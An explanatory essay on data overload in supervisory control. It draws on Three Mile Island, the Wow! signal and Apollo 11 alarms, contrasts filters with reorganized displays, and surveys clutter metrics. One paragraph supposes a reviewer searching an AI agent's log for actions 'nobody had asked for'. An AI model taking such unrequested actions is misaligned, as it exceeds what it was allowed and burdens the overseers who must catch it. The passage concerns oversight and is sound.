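# Data overload in supervisory control and how displays can escape it

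## Supervisory control and why more data can mean less understanding

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for an automated process, watches it run and steps in when needed. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a 1984 workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy describe it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. Power station crews, airline pilots on autopilot and ground controllers of spacecraft all do this work. Such a person is called an operator, a term that also covers someone who only reviews the records afterwards.

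Data overload occurs when a process produces more data than its operators can make sense of. Only a small part of the data matters, and the operators cannot find it, piece it together or see what it means. Adding sensors and storage does not solve this problem and can make it worse.

### A plant and its control room

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a convenient example because it is so well documented. Shortly after four o'clock in the morning on March 28, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Automatic systems shut down the turbine. Pressure in the reactor's cooling water rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and halted fission. These automatic responses were what the designers intended. The operators then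 had to check that the automation had done its part, find out what had gone wrong and take over whatever the automation could not handle.

The operators had displays, alarms and logs to help them. A display, such as a gauge, panel light or screen, shows the current state of the process to an operator who looks at it and knows what to look for. An alarm interrupts the operator. When a value crosses a limit that an engineer chose beforehand, a light or buzzer draws attention to something that perhaps nobody was watching, though it conveys little beyond the fact that the limit was crossed. A log records what the system did in time order, so people can reconstruct a sequence of events or compare today with last month. After the accident, William Zewe, the shift supervisor, went back to the logs to see how hot the relief valve's drain pipe had usually been.

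In the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve that should have closed after a few seconds stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes, and the water that cooled the core drained away through it. A light on the panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had therefore shut. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant alarms, and that some key indicators were where the operators could not see them. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the controls, later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The commission concluded that the control room might have been adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an accident.

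### The data availability paradox

The case is instructive because the crew had so much evidence of the leak. One emergency procedure gave a drain pipe temperature of 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the containment building. Around 4:20 the instruments that count neutrons in the core gave higher readings than normal because steam bubbles were pushing the cooling water aside. After five o'clock the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The crew did not put these signs together. Poor training had a good deal to do with that, so it would be wrong to blame the panels alone.

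In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a study for the US Air Force published in a shorter version in 2002, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) remark that most accident reports contain some version of the statement that the necessary data were "physically available" but not "operationally effective". They call the general pattern the data availability paradox. Computers keep increasing the power to collect and transmit data, while the ability to interpret it has grown far more slowly, if at all. This seems paradoxical because people in a field of work all agree that better access to data is a benefit, yet they also complain that they are drowning in it. Woods and colleagues insist that the benefit and the harm have a single cause, since making every reading available also makes the important one harder to find. When lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, the alarm lights all came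 on together, and one flight controller recalled that they were "absolutely no help at all."

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had already identified the reason. He argued that attention is the scarce resource in a world rich in information, and that a design suited to a shortage of information may be exactly wrong for a shortage of attention. Each extra gauge adds information, but when attention is scarce it also has a drawback, because the operator must either look at it or spend some effort deciding not to.

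Data are available if the operator could in principle reach them, while observability is how well the display lets people extract meaning from them. The drain pipe temperature at Three Mile Island was available, but to interpret it an operator had to remember what the pipe usually read, recall the limit in the procedure, know roughly how fast a hot pipe cools once a valve has shut, and connect all that with a pressure gauge elsewhere. A plot of the temperature over the past hour, drawn beside the curve of a pipe that is cooling normally, would have made the leak much easier to see and needed hardly any new measurement. An engineer can establish availability by going down a list of sensors, but observability is harder to establish because it depends on who is looking and what that person is trying to find out.

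Researchers have explained data overload as clutter, as too much work for the time available, and as difficulty finding what is significant. The last explanation must account for the fact that people are often very good at finding what is significant, even on a bad display.

### The "Wow!" signal

Woods and colleagues took their example from radio astronomy. In 1973 Ohio State University began using its Big Ear telescope to search for radio signals from other civilizations. Most natural radio sources spread their energy over a wide range of frequencies, so the team looked for signals in a narrow range, like those from a transmitter. The observatory had lost its federal funding, and people with other jobs kept the search going in their spare time, including Jerry Ehman, who had written part of the software. Every three or four days a technician restarted the computer and dropped off the printouts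 at Ehman's home.

A page of that printout looks like scattered typing. Ehman (2007), in *The Big Ear Wow! Signal (30th Anniversary Report)*, explains how to read it. The receiver divided the incoming signal into 50 channels, and each channel had its own column. Every 12 seconds the printer added a line, with room for a single character per channel, and the program arrived at that character in a few steps:

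1. It averaged ten seconds of readings from the channel.
2. It subtracted the channel's baseline, a running average made up of one-sixth of the current reading and five-sixths of the previous baseline.
3. It divided the remainder by the channel's standard deviation, the usual size of its random fluctuations, which it also kept up to date. The result is the signal-to-noise ratio.
4. It dropped the fraction and printed a blank for 0, a digit for 1 to 9, and a letter for anything from 10 (A) to 35 (Z).

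When a reading passed a certain threshold, the program did not update the baseline or the standard deviation, because a strong signal would otherwise have raised the norm it was measured against. The code also had a flaw. According to Ehman's *Explanation of the Code "6EQUJ5" On the Wow! Computer Printout*, values of 36 and above started again from the bottom, so a 38 would have printed as a 3. This did not worry him much, because a reader who knew what shape to expect would have spotted the jump.

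The run that began on August 15, 1977 filled 74 pages. *Arecibo Wow! II* (Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 82 lines to a page, which comes to about 300,000 character positions, most of them blanks or low digits. Ehman went through the pages a few days later, probably on August 19. He had done this "a thousand times", as Kawa's newspaper profile *The "Wow!" Signal* (1994) puts it. The column for channel 2 contained the characters 6, E, Q, U, J and 5, one below the other. He marked them in red pen and wrote "Wow!" in the margin.

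Decoded, the six characters are 6, 14, 26, 30, 19 and 5 times the background noise. Ehman did not need to work that out on paper. Big Ear could not turn to follow an object, so the Earth's rotation carried its beam across the sky, and a small source fixed among the stars would grow stronger as the beam came onto it and fade as the beam moved off. This signal rose and fell that way over about 72 seconds. When Ehman later compared the six values with the telescope's known response to a point source, the correlation was above 0.99. There is no particular reason to expect interference from the ground to follow that curve. The neighboring columns showed nothing unusual, so the signal was narrow. The telescope also had two receiving horns side by side, and a reader who knew this would expect a steady source to show up twice, about three minutes apart. This one showed up only once, so it had probably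 switched on or off in between.

Anyone can see that the letters stand out, but a layman does not know that they represent multiples of the noise, or that the pages had shown little but low random values for months. He also does not know what the astronomers were hoping to find or what it would look like in this notation. Many people seem to have taken the characters for a message. According to the Big Ear website, Ehman wrote his short explanation because people sent in mail that showed they did not know what the symbols meant.

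Even the experts had assumed that frequency rose with channel number, when in fact it fell. Méndez and colleagues found the error by checking the old records against hydrogen clouds whose motion astronomers now know. They got the wrong speeds until they reversed the order of the channels. The correction moves the signal from about 1420.46 to 1420.73 megahertz. The source is still unidentified, but they think a natural origin is most likely, possibly connected with small, cold clouds of hydrogen.

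The case shows that people can read data this way, but it is no reason to be complacent about crude displays. The story is famous because Ehman caught the signal, and a signal that a tired reader missed would have gone unreported. Woods and colleagues similarly note that this kind of reading takes a great investment in expertise and that skilled people still miss things.

### How people find what matters

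Part of the explanation is perceptual grouping. People see marks that are close together, lined up or similar as a group, before any deliberate thought. Because each channel had its own column, six successive readings of one channel stood directly under one another, and on a nearly empty page they looked like a single object. If the computer had printed the same data as one continuous string, channel after channel, the six characters would have been 50 positions apart, and I doubt that Ehman or anyone else would have noticed them. Designers can use this grouping when they decide which data to place together.

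The next part is attention, which two things direct. The first is the person's goals. Woods and colleagues cite eye-movement studies in which viewers look mostly at the areas that are informative to them, and reading studies in which people attend to the places in a story where something is likely to help or block the main character's plans. Goals can also misdirect attention. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned to keep the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water, from filling up completely. They watched the water level in the tank rise, concluded that the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps while the core was losing its cooling.

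Events also direct attention. A flash, a sudden movement or a loud noise draws people away from what they are doing, and alarms depend on this. Alarms work well when such events are rare, but when 100 arrive within minutes, each one pulls the operator away from the one before.

People are also sensitive to departures from what they expect, including the absence of something that should be there, but they need a norm to compare against. Big Ear's program used each channel's recent background as the norm and printed characters showing how far the signal had strayed from it, so ordinary noise left the paper almost blank. At Three Mile Island the norm had shifted. A valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the drain pipe's temperature was commonly close to 200°F, and when Zewe saw what he remembered as about 230°F, he attributed it to leftover heat. The same reading would have been much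 harder to explain away if the valve had been tight before the accident.

People can also notice that something is odd without understanding it. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and saw that the pressurizer level was very high while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen before. He recognized at once that the situation was very unusual, but the leak went on for more than another hour and a half.

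People use these abilities with little effort in a street or a forest. On a screen, using them depends on what the designer has placed together, what moves or lights up, and what standard of comparison the display gives. Woods and colleagues suggest that when those choices are poor, an adult sees the display as William James said a newborn sees the world, as a "great blooming, buzzing confusion."

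Many people who work nowhere near a reactor now face these conditions. A clinician starting a shift in intensive care opens the record of a patient she has never met, with years of notes and a night's worth of monitor readings, and has to find out what changed and whether it matters for this patient. A security analyst works through a queue of alerts from software that monitors a company's network. Most of the alerts are harmless, and a competent intruder tries to look like ordinary traffic.

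The third is someone who reviews the log of an AI agent, a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. The log holds the agent's messages, its commands to the tools and their results, and the reviewer usually was not watching as it happened. She may be looking for the step where the work went wrong, or for something the agent did that nobody had asked for. Ehman's six dense characters were on nearly empty paper, but the reviewer's pages are full, and the step she needs may look no different from the rest.

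## Deciding what kind of overload it is

People who complain of too much data can mean quite different things, and fixing one problem can make another worse. The three explanations are clutter, workload and difficulty finding what is significant. Woods and colleagues think the last is the root of the problem.

### Too much on the screen

The problem is clutter when an operator knows what she wants, such as the pressure in a certain tank, but is slow to find it or reads the number next to it by mistake. The obvious remedy is to show less. In the early 1980s, display designers began to ask how much data people can take in at once, and some guidelines limited the share of the screen that could be lit.

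Woods and colleagues think this approach was mostly unproductive. Data that a designer takes off one screen usually end up on another, where the operator has to look for them. The guidelines also counted the wrong thing, because people see objects. The psychologist Max Wertheimer remarked that the view from his window contained, in theory, 327 nuances of brightness and color, but that he saw sky, house and trees. Extra marks can therefore make a display easier to read if they tie loose elements together. Some of the data the designer removes will also be needed one day. One accident scenario for nuclear plants is hard to diagnose because the crucial reading is usually unimportant.

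Tidying a messy screen is still worthwhile. It is the right fix when the operator knows what she is looking for, though it helps little when she does not.

### Too much work for the time

Workload is the problem when items pile up faster than anyone can look at them. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who had 24 hours to report everything he knew about the command and control structures of a country that no analyst had ever followed. His keyword searches of one in-house database returned 42,000 documents, and he estimated that he could scan 15,000 in a day.

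At that rate he needed 2.8 days. In the one day he had, he could get through about 36 percent of the documents, which left 27,000 unread and no time to write the answer. Getting through 15,000 documents in a ten-hour day allowed 2.4 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to scan one. If he took them in no particular order, he had a 36 percent chance of seeing any given document. If two documents made sense only together, his chance of seeing both was about 13 percent.

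On the workload account, one remedy is to get help from colleagues or from software that searches, sorts and flags. Three analysts could have scanned the whole pile in a day. But if they had split it at random, two related documents would have reached the same person only a third of the time, so somebody would also have had to combine their findings. Mission control for the space shuttle worked this way, with specialists who each watched one part of the data and supervisors who combined their reports.

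People also have to coordinate with software. Woods and colleagues cite airline cockpits and operating rooms, where developers introduced automation to save work and found that it also created work, often at the busiest moments. Pilots had to work out what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

This kind of overload certainly persists. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites an estimate that a small fleet of drones can produce hundreds of terabytes of data a day, while the time for analysis has shrunk in some wars from days or weeks to hours or minutes. But more time would have solved only part of the analyst's problem. He did not know the country, so he could have overlooked the decisive document even with it in front of him.

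### Not knowing what matters

Here the operator has the data, and perhaps the time, but does not see what the data mean. Woods and colleagues trace this to context sensitivity, meaning that the significance of a datum depends on some, but not all, details of the situation. A simple filter could pick out the important data if no other details mattered, but interpretation would be impossible if every detail did.

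Their main example is a message that valve X in an industrial plant is closed. The message is the same in every row of this table, but what else the operator knows changes.

| What else the operator knows | What the message means to her | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A valve is closed | Nothing yet |
| The valve should be open in the current mode of operation | A component is in the wrong position | Put it right |
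| Path A to reservoir H runs through the valve | The plant cannot supply H by path A | Restore the path, or plan without it |
| The plant is trying to supply H by that path now, and the flow is below target | A process under way is failing | Repair it, or cope with the shortage |
| Another path is available, or H is unimportant at the moment | Very little | Attend to something else |

What an alarm means also depends on what the operator is thinking. If she believes the plant is running normally, an alarm means that it may not be. If she is weighing several explanations of a fault, the same alarm may count for or against one of them. If she has settled on an explanation and is carrying out a repair, it may mean that her explanation is wrong.

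The message can also be false. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. HSE, the British safety regulator, records this in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* and adds that the control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process. An operator can catch such an error only by comparing the valve's reported position with other readings, such as flows and levels, and an overview makes that much easier.

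### The alarms on Apollo 11

On July 20, 1969, seven and a half minutes before the first landing on the Moon, the lunar module's computer raised an alarm with the code 1202. The astronauts had not encountered it in training, according to collectSPACE (2016). One of the controllers in Houston asked, "What's a 1202?"

Adler, who wrote part of the lunar module's software, explains the code in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998). The computer had seven blocks of working memory and gave one to each job it ran. If none was free for a new job, it raised a 1202 alarm. Some jobs also needed one of five larger blocks, and when those ran out the computer raised a 1201. During the descent, the radar switches were in the wrong position, so the computer kept scheduling jobs to process radar data that did not exist, and these jobs filled the memory.

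Both codes therefore meant the computer had run out of room. Whether this was dangerous depended on what the computer did next. It restarted itself, resumed essential work, such as steering the engine, near where it had left off, and dropped the useless radar jobs, so the landing could go on. With other symptoms, the same code might have been a reason to abort. The controllers had rules for this, which Woods and colleagues quote from a history of the program. A certain alarm was harmless if it came once, or if it kept coming while the other indicators were fine. Some alarms called for an abort the first time they appeared.

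They had these rules because they had made a mistake 15 days earlier. According to Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, a simulation on July 5 included a 1201 alarm. The guidance officer, Steve Bales, could not identify it and aborted the landing. The simulation supervisor reprimanded the team and gave them four more hours of training on program alarms the next day. The engineers also quickly studied every alarm. Garman's *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing* shows the resulting pencil checklist, which lay under the plexiglass of his console during the real landing.

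The story only partly supports Woods and colleagues. The meaning of a 1202 did depend on context, but people who knew the computer well could work out the relevant context beforehand and fit it on a sheet of paper. Woods and colleagues allow for such cases. They call techniques "sharpening" if they compute part of what is relevant where people understand the effect of context well.

Such a checklist is hard to imagine for a war. In the Zairean civil war of 1997, report after report said that a town had fallen to the rebels, but the significance differed from town to town. The fall of Lubutu meant that the rebels were pursuing refugees from a rival ethnic group. At Lubumbashi the issue was control of minerals. The fall of Kasindi showed that Uganda had sent forces across the border, and the fall of Kisangani showed that the rebels could fight government troops effectively.

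### Four ways around the problem

Woods and colleagues describe four "finesses," their word for remedies that work around context sensitivity instead of dealing with it.

The simplest response to overload is to cut down the data, but data that seem unimportant can matter later. Reports from before 1997 about the Zairean politician Laurent Kabila would have looked like good candidates for deletion, because he was a minor figure. Then he emerged as the leader of the rebels, and his old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda became one key to the war. Developers reply that they move less important data to a secondary screen instead of deleting them. But the operator will look there only if she already suspects that something is relevant.

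Another approach is to sort the data into fixed levels of importance. At Milford Haven, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. Most of the system's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many were only informative. Such schemes tend to end up with too many high-priority alarms, though a well-run one would arguably have done better than this. An engineer who must choose one priority for all situations can nearly always think of a situation in which the alarm would be important, and nobody will blame her for choosing "high".

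Developers can also hand the judgment to an intelligent program, but programs can be overloaded with data too. In the mid-1980s, some developers connected diagnostic software directly to the sensors of a running process. Until then, people had picked out the significant findings and typed them in. The software applied its full reasoning to every change in every reading and immediately bogged down. It recovered only after the developers gave it context by adding a layer that predicted what the process should be doing and passed on only departures from that prediction, including expected changes that did not happen. Today's language models can take in far more context than those programs could, but that does not show how well they judge relevance.

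The last finesse uses word statistics, as keyword search does. Words correspond only loosely to subjects. "Ariane" is a rocket and a woman's name, and "ESA" can stand for the European Space Agency or the Executive Suite Association. Different words can also describe the same event, as when a rocket "failed" in one report and "exploded" in another. Woods and colleagues add that users often cannot tell why a program ranked one document above another, so many prefer to sort by date, a simpler order that they know how to interpret. Software that draws documents as points on a map has a related weakness. It reduces many dimensions to two, which can put unlike documents close together, and people naturally assume that neighboring points are alike.

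In 1998 Woods and colleagues wrote that designers of alarm systems had tried all four "with minimal success". In 2002 Woods and colleagues argued that new technology makes overload worse when it ignores context sensitivity or tries to finesse it. Still, the 1998 report described a finesse as in one sense a positive, pragmatic adaptation, because it can shrink a problem enough for experienced people to manage the rest.

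### Five constraints on a solution

Woods and colleagues then set out what a real solution would have to do.

1. **It should select by emphasis.** Every remedy favors some data over others. A spotlight does this and leaves the rest of the stage visible, whereas a filter takes the rest away. Operators need the rest when circumstances change or their first guess turns out wrong.
2. **Organization precedes selectivity.** Nobody can pick out what matters until there are meaningful groups, objects or events to pick from. If software had grouped the 42,000 documents by headquarters or by commander, the analyst could have decided where to look. By default, computers arrange data in the units that suit collection and storage, such as one sensor or one file, and those are seldom the units people think in.
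3. **It must deal with context.** A display can show a value beside related values, or beside the course that an operator would expect. Otherwise she has to supply all this from memory. The designer first has to learn which relationships matter in that line of work.
4. **Observability is more than availability.** The test is whether a display helps people notice things that they were neither looking for nor expecting. Airliners of the 1990s did badly here. Small labels showed what mode the automation was in, and one pilot complained that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it."
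5. **It needs a conceptual space.** This is a frame of reference in which position means something, as on a map or a timeline. Big Ear's printout had one, with time running down the page and frequency across it. Most kinds of work need several, along with a way to move between them.

These requirements are demanding, and Woods and colleagues admit that the methods they favor have drawbacks. A display built around a model of the process is only as good as the model, which may not fit the situation. When the data are uncertain and the stakes high, experts tend to go back to the raw numbers. Each new display is also custom-built for one setting, so it costs much more than a filter that a company can buy and install.

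### The case for better filters

Shirky (2010) comes close to the opposite view in *It's Not Information Overload. It's Filter Failure*. He argues that people have had too much to read since the 1500s, when an ordinary literate person could first get more books than they could finish in a lifetime. People managed because publishers lost money on books that nobody bought and therefore chose carefully what to print. The internet removed that filter by making publishing nearly free. In Shirky's view, abundance is normal, and a person who feels swamped should ask which filter has just broken.

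His example is spam. He once thought his spam had doubled, but when he checked, it had risen by only 25 percent. The increase was just large enough that the arrangements he relied on stopped working.

Search engines are better evidence, since they routinely find what people want in collections vastly larger than 42,000 documents. Even Nicholas Carr, one of Shirky's critics, agrees in Rough Type's *Situational overload and ambient overload* that filters have been good at finding the needle in the haystack, from library catalogues to Google. But he complains that they now deliver "haystack-sized piles of needles", more interesting material than anyone can keep up with. This is a workload problem, and on his account better filters make it worse.

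Edge's *Information Overload* sides with Shirky. It argues that a digital filter does not destroy what it leaves out, so another filter can still retrieve it. This bears directly on Woods and colleagues. It is a good answer to the worry about lost data, but a weaker one to the worry about an operator who has no reason to try another filter.

Both sides seem to be right about their own examples. An advertisement for fake watches is spam whenever it arrives and whatever else is going on, and a filtering mistake usually does little harm. A person who types a query into a search engine supplies much of the context herself, and she can see when the results are poor and try again. In a control room, the importance of a reading can change within minutes, the operator may not know what to ask for, and she may learn of a mistake only when something breaks. Shirky says that all filters are temporary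 and need retuning, which is tolerable for email, but a control room crew cannot retune its filters in the middle of an accident.

The evidence does not show how common each situation is. Woods and colleagues rely on argument, accident reports and field studies in places such as shuttle mission control, cockpits and nuclear plants. Their later study of analysts investigating the Ariane 501 rocket failure observed only ten people and had no comparison group. Accident reports are also a biased sample, because investigators write up the case in which a filter hid an important reading, but nobody writes up the many shifts on which the same filter spared the crew a nuisance. The evidence lacks a fair comparison of similar operators doing the same work with a well-tuned filter and with a reorganized display. On the other side, Shirky offers little beyond his own inbox and some stories about Facebook.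 Meaning almost certainly depends on context, but how often this defeats a filter has to be determined separately for each workplace.

### A short diagnostic procedure

The three accounts make different predictions about what would help, so a designer can test them on a few real cases. The steps below are a rule of thumb.

1. **Collect cases.** Choose several in which operators missed something, and a few ordinary ones. Write down which data mattered, where they were and what the operators knew at the time. Leave out whatever they learned later, because hindsight makes the crucial item look obvious.
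2. **Do the arithmetic.** Divide the number of items by the rate at which a person can examine them. If the answer is 2.8 days and the deadline is tomorrow, there is a workload problem, whatever else may be wrong.
3. **Take away the time pressure.** Give a skilled operator who does not know the outcome the same displays and plenty of time. If she now finds the answer, extra staff, better search or automation will probably help.
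4. **Ask for a particular item.** If she knows what she is looking for and still takes long to find it on the screen, the trouble is clutter.
5. **Show her the crucial item alone and ask what it means.** Note everything she wants to know before she will answer. If the list is long, the trouble is significance, and the list is a first draft of what the display should put beside that item.
6. **Change the situation.** Ask a few experts how important the same item would be in several different circumstances. If their ratings hardly move, a filter or a fixed priority will do and will cost less. If the ratings swing widely, the designer should reorganize the display before removing anything from it.

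There is also a quicker check for alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An engineer can check a list of alarms against these criteria in a few days. This should probably happen before the interviews, so that the experts don't spend time on alarms nobody needs.

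## Measuring clutter and density

Unless designers measure a display's clutter before changing it, they can't tell afterwards whether the change helped. They can count the items on the screen, analyze a screenshot with software, ask people how cluttered the display looks, or time people as they use it. These methods often give different results.

Clutter depends on the user as well as the picture. After reviewing its many definitions, the human factors researchers Nadine Moacdieh and Nadine Sarter proposed defining clutter as the harm to performance and attention when dense data, poor organization and irrelevant information combine (quoted in Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*). The same display can therefore be cluttered for a novice but not for an expert, and a score that software computes from the picture alone only predicts how well people will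 perform.

### Counting characters

Early computer terminals showed text in a fixed grid, commonly 24 lines of 80 characters, or 1,920 cells. In 1983 Thomas Tullis proposed several measures for such screens. The simplest is overall density, the share of cells that hold a character. A screen with 480 of its 1,920 cells filled has a density of 25 percent.

An old guideline recommended lighting about 18 percent of the pixels. The 25 percent screen doesn't necessarily exceed that, because its figure counts character cells rather than pixels. If an average character lights a quarter of the dots in its cell, the screen lights only about 6 percent of its pixels. With black text on a white background, the same screen lights about 94 percent, roughly fifteen times as many, but people wouldn't find it fifteen times as cluttered.

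Density also doesn't depend on how the characters are arranged. Both panels below have 120 cells and 30 characters, so both have a density of 25 percent. The letters stand for three pumps and the numbers for five readings from each pump.

```
Scattered                     Grouped

C2    A5          B1  A3      A1        B1        C1
    B4       C5               A2        B2        C2
 A1      C3    B5    A4       A3        B3        C3
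      B2            C1        A4        B4        C4
B3         C4   A2            A5        B5        C5
```

Suppose an operator wants one particular reading and looks at the items one at a time, in no special order. In the scattered panel, she will look at 8 of the 15 items on average. In the grouped panel, she can tell from a single item whether she is in the right column, so she needs about 4 looks on average, one in a wrong column and three in the right one. The gap widens on a bigger screen with 60 readings, where the average is 30.5 looks if the readings are scattered and 8 if they are in ten groups of six.

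Sourulahti and Jokinen (2026), in *Modeling Adaptive Visual Search in Semantically Hierarchical Layouts*, built a computer model that learns by trial and error where to look next. When items with related meanings are placed together, the model learns to skip a whole group after looking at one item of the wrong kind. A short memory also hinders its search less in these layouts, because it can mark a group as finished instead of remembering every item in it. The model reproduced people's search times and eye movements in two experiments.

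Besides overall density, Tullis measured three aspects of arrangement: local density (how full the area around each character is), grouping (how many clusters the characters form, and how big they are) and layout complexity (how irregularly the items line up). A limit on overall density leaves out all three. Researchers still use similar measures, and *The Effects of Visual Complexity and Task Difficulty* lists local density, grouping and alignment among the ways to measure an interface.

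A count of elements can also reflect the operator's task. *ATIM* (2026), a model of how long operators take to act in digital nuclear control rooms, divides the number of targets by the number of visible elements, so one target among 13 elements scores 1/13. A separate ratio gives the share of elements that closely resemble one another. Finding one pump among four is harder when their names are nearly identical, even though the density is the same.

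### Measuring the picture

Maps, photographs and most modern dashboards have no character cells. In *Measuring visual clutter*, Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano (2007) tested three measures that work on any image.

Edge density is the easiest to compute. Software marks every pixel where the brightness changes sharply, and then

edge density = edge pixels ÷ all pixels

An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 50,000 edge pixels has an edge density of 0.05. Rosenholtz and colleagues published free code for the other two measures as *Feature Congestion and Subband Entropy measures of visual clutter*, where they note that edge density takes only two lines of code.

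Subband entropy rests on the idea that a cluttered picture contains more visual information. The software splits the picture into layers, or subbands, each with detail of one size and direction, such as fine vertical lines. It sorts the values in each layer into bins and computes the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Four equally full bins give 2 bits. If one bin holds 97 percent of the values and three others hold 1 percent each, the result is about 0.24 bits. A plain surface has little detail in any layer, so nearly all its values fall into one bin. The final score is a weighted average over the layers.

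Feature congestion starts from an analogy. The more cluttered a display is, the harder it is to add an item that would reliably draw attention. A red dot stands out on a gray screen, but a screen that already uses every color has none left for the purpose. The calculation has four steps:

1. The software maps the picture's color, contrast and line orientation at several scales.
2. Around each point, it measures how much each feature varies. For contrast, this is the standard deviation. A color takes three numbers to describe, so the software uses the volume of an ellipsoid fitted to the nearby colors, which is proportional to √det(S), where S is their covariance matrix.
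3. For each feature, it keeps the largest value across the scales.
4. It adds the three features with fixed weights and averages the sum over the picture: score = mean of (w₁ × color + w₂ × contrast + w₃ × orientation).

The map is often more useful to a designer than the score averaged from it, because the map shows where the congestion is.

All three measures correlated well with search performance in complex images. Only feature congestion accounts for how much the colors vary, and a further experiment indicated that this matters. Anyone comparing scores across studies should check how each was computed. For example, *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* (Chu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes feature congestion with an entropy formula that differs from the steps above.

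### Asking and watching people

Ratings are easy to collect. In cockpit research, pilots have rated displays for overall clutter and for qualities such as density and redundancy. In *Measurement and Modeling of Display Clutter in Advanced Flight Deck Technologies*, Stelzer, Kaber and colleagues (2012) had six commercial pilots fly simulated approaches at three levels of clutter to relate such ratings to how well the pilots flew. The sample was small, but airline pilots are much harder to recruit than students.

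The other approach is to record how people perform. Moacdieh and Sarter (2017), in *The Effects of Data Density, Display Organization, and Stress on Search Performance*, varied the number of items and their arrangement separately, which few studies had done. Twenty engineering students looked for an icon in a mock graphics program with either 119 icons or about 40. The icons were either grouped by function in labeled boxes or scattered at random. The students had to say whether the target appeared exactly once, which made them search the whole screen. The times in this table are approximate and were calculated from the averages in the paper.

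| Display | Search time | Errors in 120 trials | Clutter rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few icons, grouped | 4.0 s | 4 | 3.0 |
| Few icons, scattered | 5.4 s | 4 | 4.7 |
| Many icons, grouped | 8.2 s | 1 | 6.2 |
| Many icons, scattered | 11.4 s | 20 | 8.5 |

Grouping the icons saved time, but not enough to make up for tripling their number. Nearly all the extra errors occurred in the crowded, scattered display. The ratings rose with search time and did not reflect that the crowded but grouped display produced the fewest errors. The single error recorded for that display should be treated with some caution, because the error counts are small and the interaction between number and arrangement was not statistically significant for errors. Still, a designer who relied on the ratings might have removed icons from a display that people were using accurately.

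Eye tracking helps explain the delays. Moacdieh and Sarter laid a grid over the screen and divided the number of grid cells that people looked at by the total number of cells. This share roughly doubled with the larger number of icons and also rose when the icons were scattered. Another measure, the nearest neighbor index, compares the average distance between neighboring fixations with the distance expected by chance:

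NNI = average nearest distance ÷ (0.5 × √(A ÷ N))

A is the area of the display and N is the number of fixations. The index rose from 0.44 to 0.62 when the display had more icons but fell from 0.56 to 0.50 when it was poorly organized, so it can help tell the two problems apart. When icons were scattered, people had to inspect each one, and their fixations bunched together. *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* similarly links a wider spread of gaze to slower answers on a nuclear accident-response display.

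Time pressure made the students about a second faster and did not significantly increase their errors. Moacdieh and Sarter suspect the task was too simple. Their earlier experiment with electronic medical records is the better guide to a hospital ward. In that experiment, clutter made physicians slower to find information and more likely to miss things, and stress made the misses worse.

### How well the scores predict

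Warden and colleagues tested feature congestion with an augmented-reality headset. The analysis covered 49 students, who read a map or searched the outdoor scene behind it for soldiers and vehicles. The maps had about 4, 15 or 22 icons, with average congestion scores of 3.1, 3.8 and 4.9. When the map lay over the scene, students answered more slowly and made more errors if either image had a higher score. Each extra point on the map's score added roughly 10 percent to the time needed to search the scene. But the researchers had raised the map's score by adding icons, so counting the icons might have predicted the delays about as well.

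A single clutter score for a whole screen also doesn't account for where the person is looking. *Can Peripheral Representations Improve Clutter Metrics on Complex Scenes?* (Deza, 2016) reports an experiment in which people had to detect a target while keeping their eyes on a fixed point. The correlation between feature congestion and the share of targets detected was −0.19. Adjusting the measure for the loss of detail away from the center of gaze strengthened the correlation to −0.82. For a control room, this suggests measuring the clutter around an important alarm relative to where the operator normally looks.

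Navy researchers made a measure for charts. Lohrenz, Layne and colleagues (2006), in *Feature Clustering to Measure Clutter in Electronic Displays*, group neighboring pixels of similar color and compute each group's density:

D = Σ(W × N) ÷ A

N is the number of pixels of a given color, A is the group's area, and the weight W falls from 1 toward 0 as that color gets further from the group's starting color. The clutter score is 1 minus the area-weighted average density. A large patch of plain blue sea scores close to 0, and the score rose as the researchers added features to a chart. Lohrenz was the only person who rated the charts in this first test. A later version did better, correlating at 0.86 with people's ratings of aeronautical charts.

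Results for data graphics conflict. Ellemose and Elmqvist (2025), in *Eye of the Beholder*, had 318 people rate the complexity of 640 charts from the internet. Feature congestion correlated with the ratings at 0.21 after they excluded one extreme image, and subband entropy at 0.19, so each explained about 4 percent of the variation. A regression on features a researcher coded by hand, such as chart type and whether the chart had an adequate legend, explained 49 percent. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, also estimated the ratings well without training on them.

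Chu and colleagues had more success with image measures. They asked 349 people to compare pairs from a set of 1,800 images, and 12 measures together explained 41 percent of the variation in perceived complexity. Edge density contributed most, and feature congestion added little overall.

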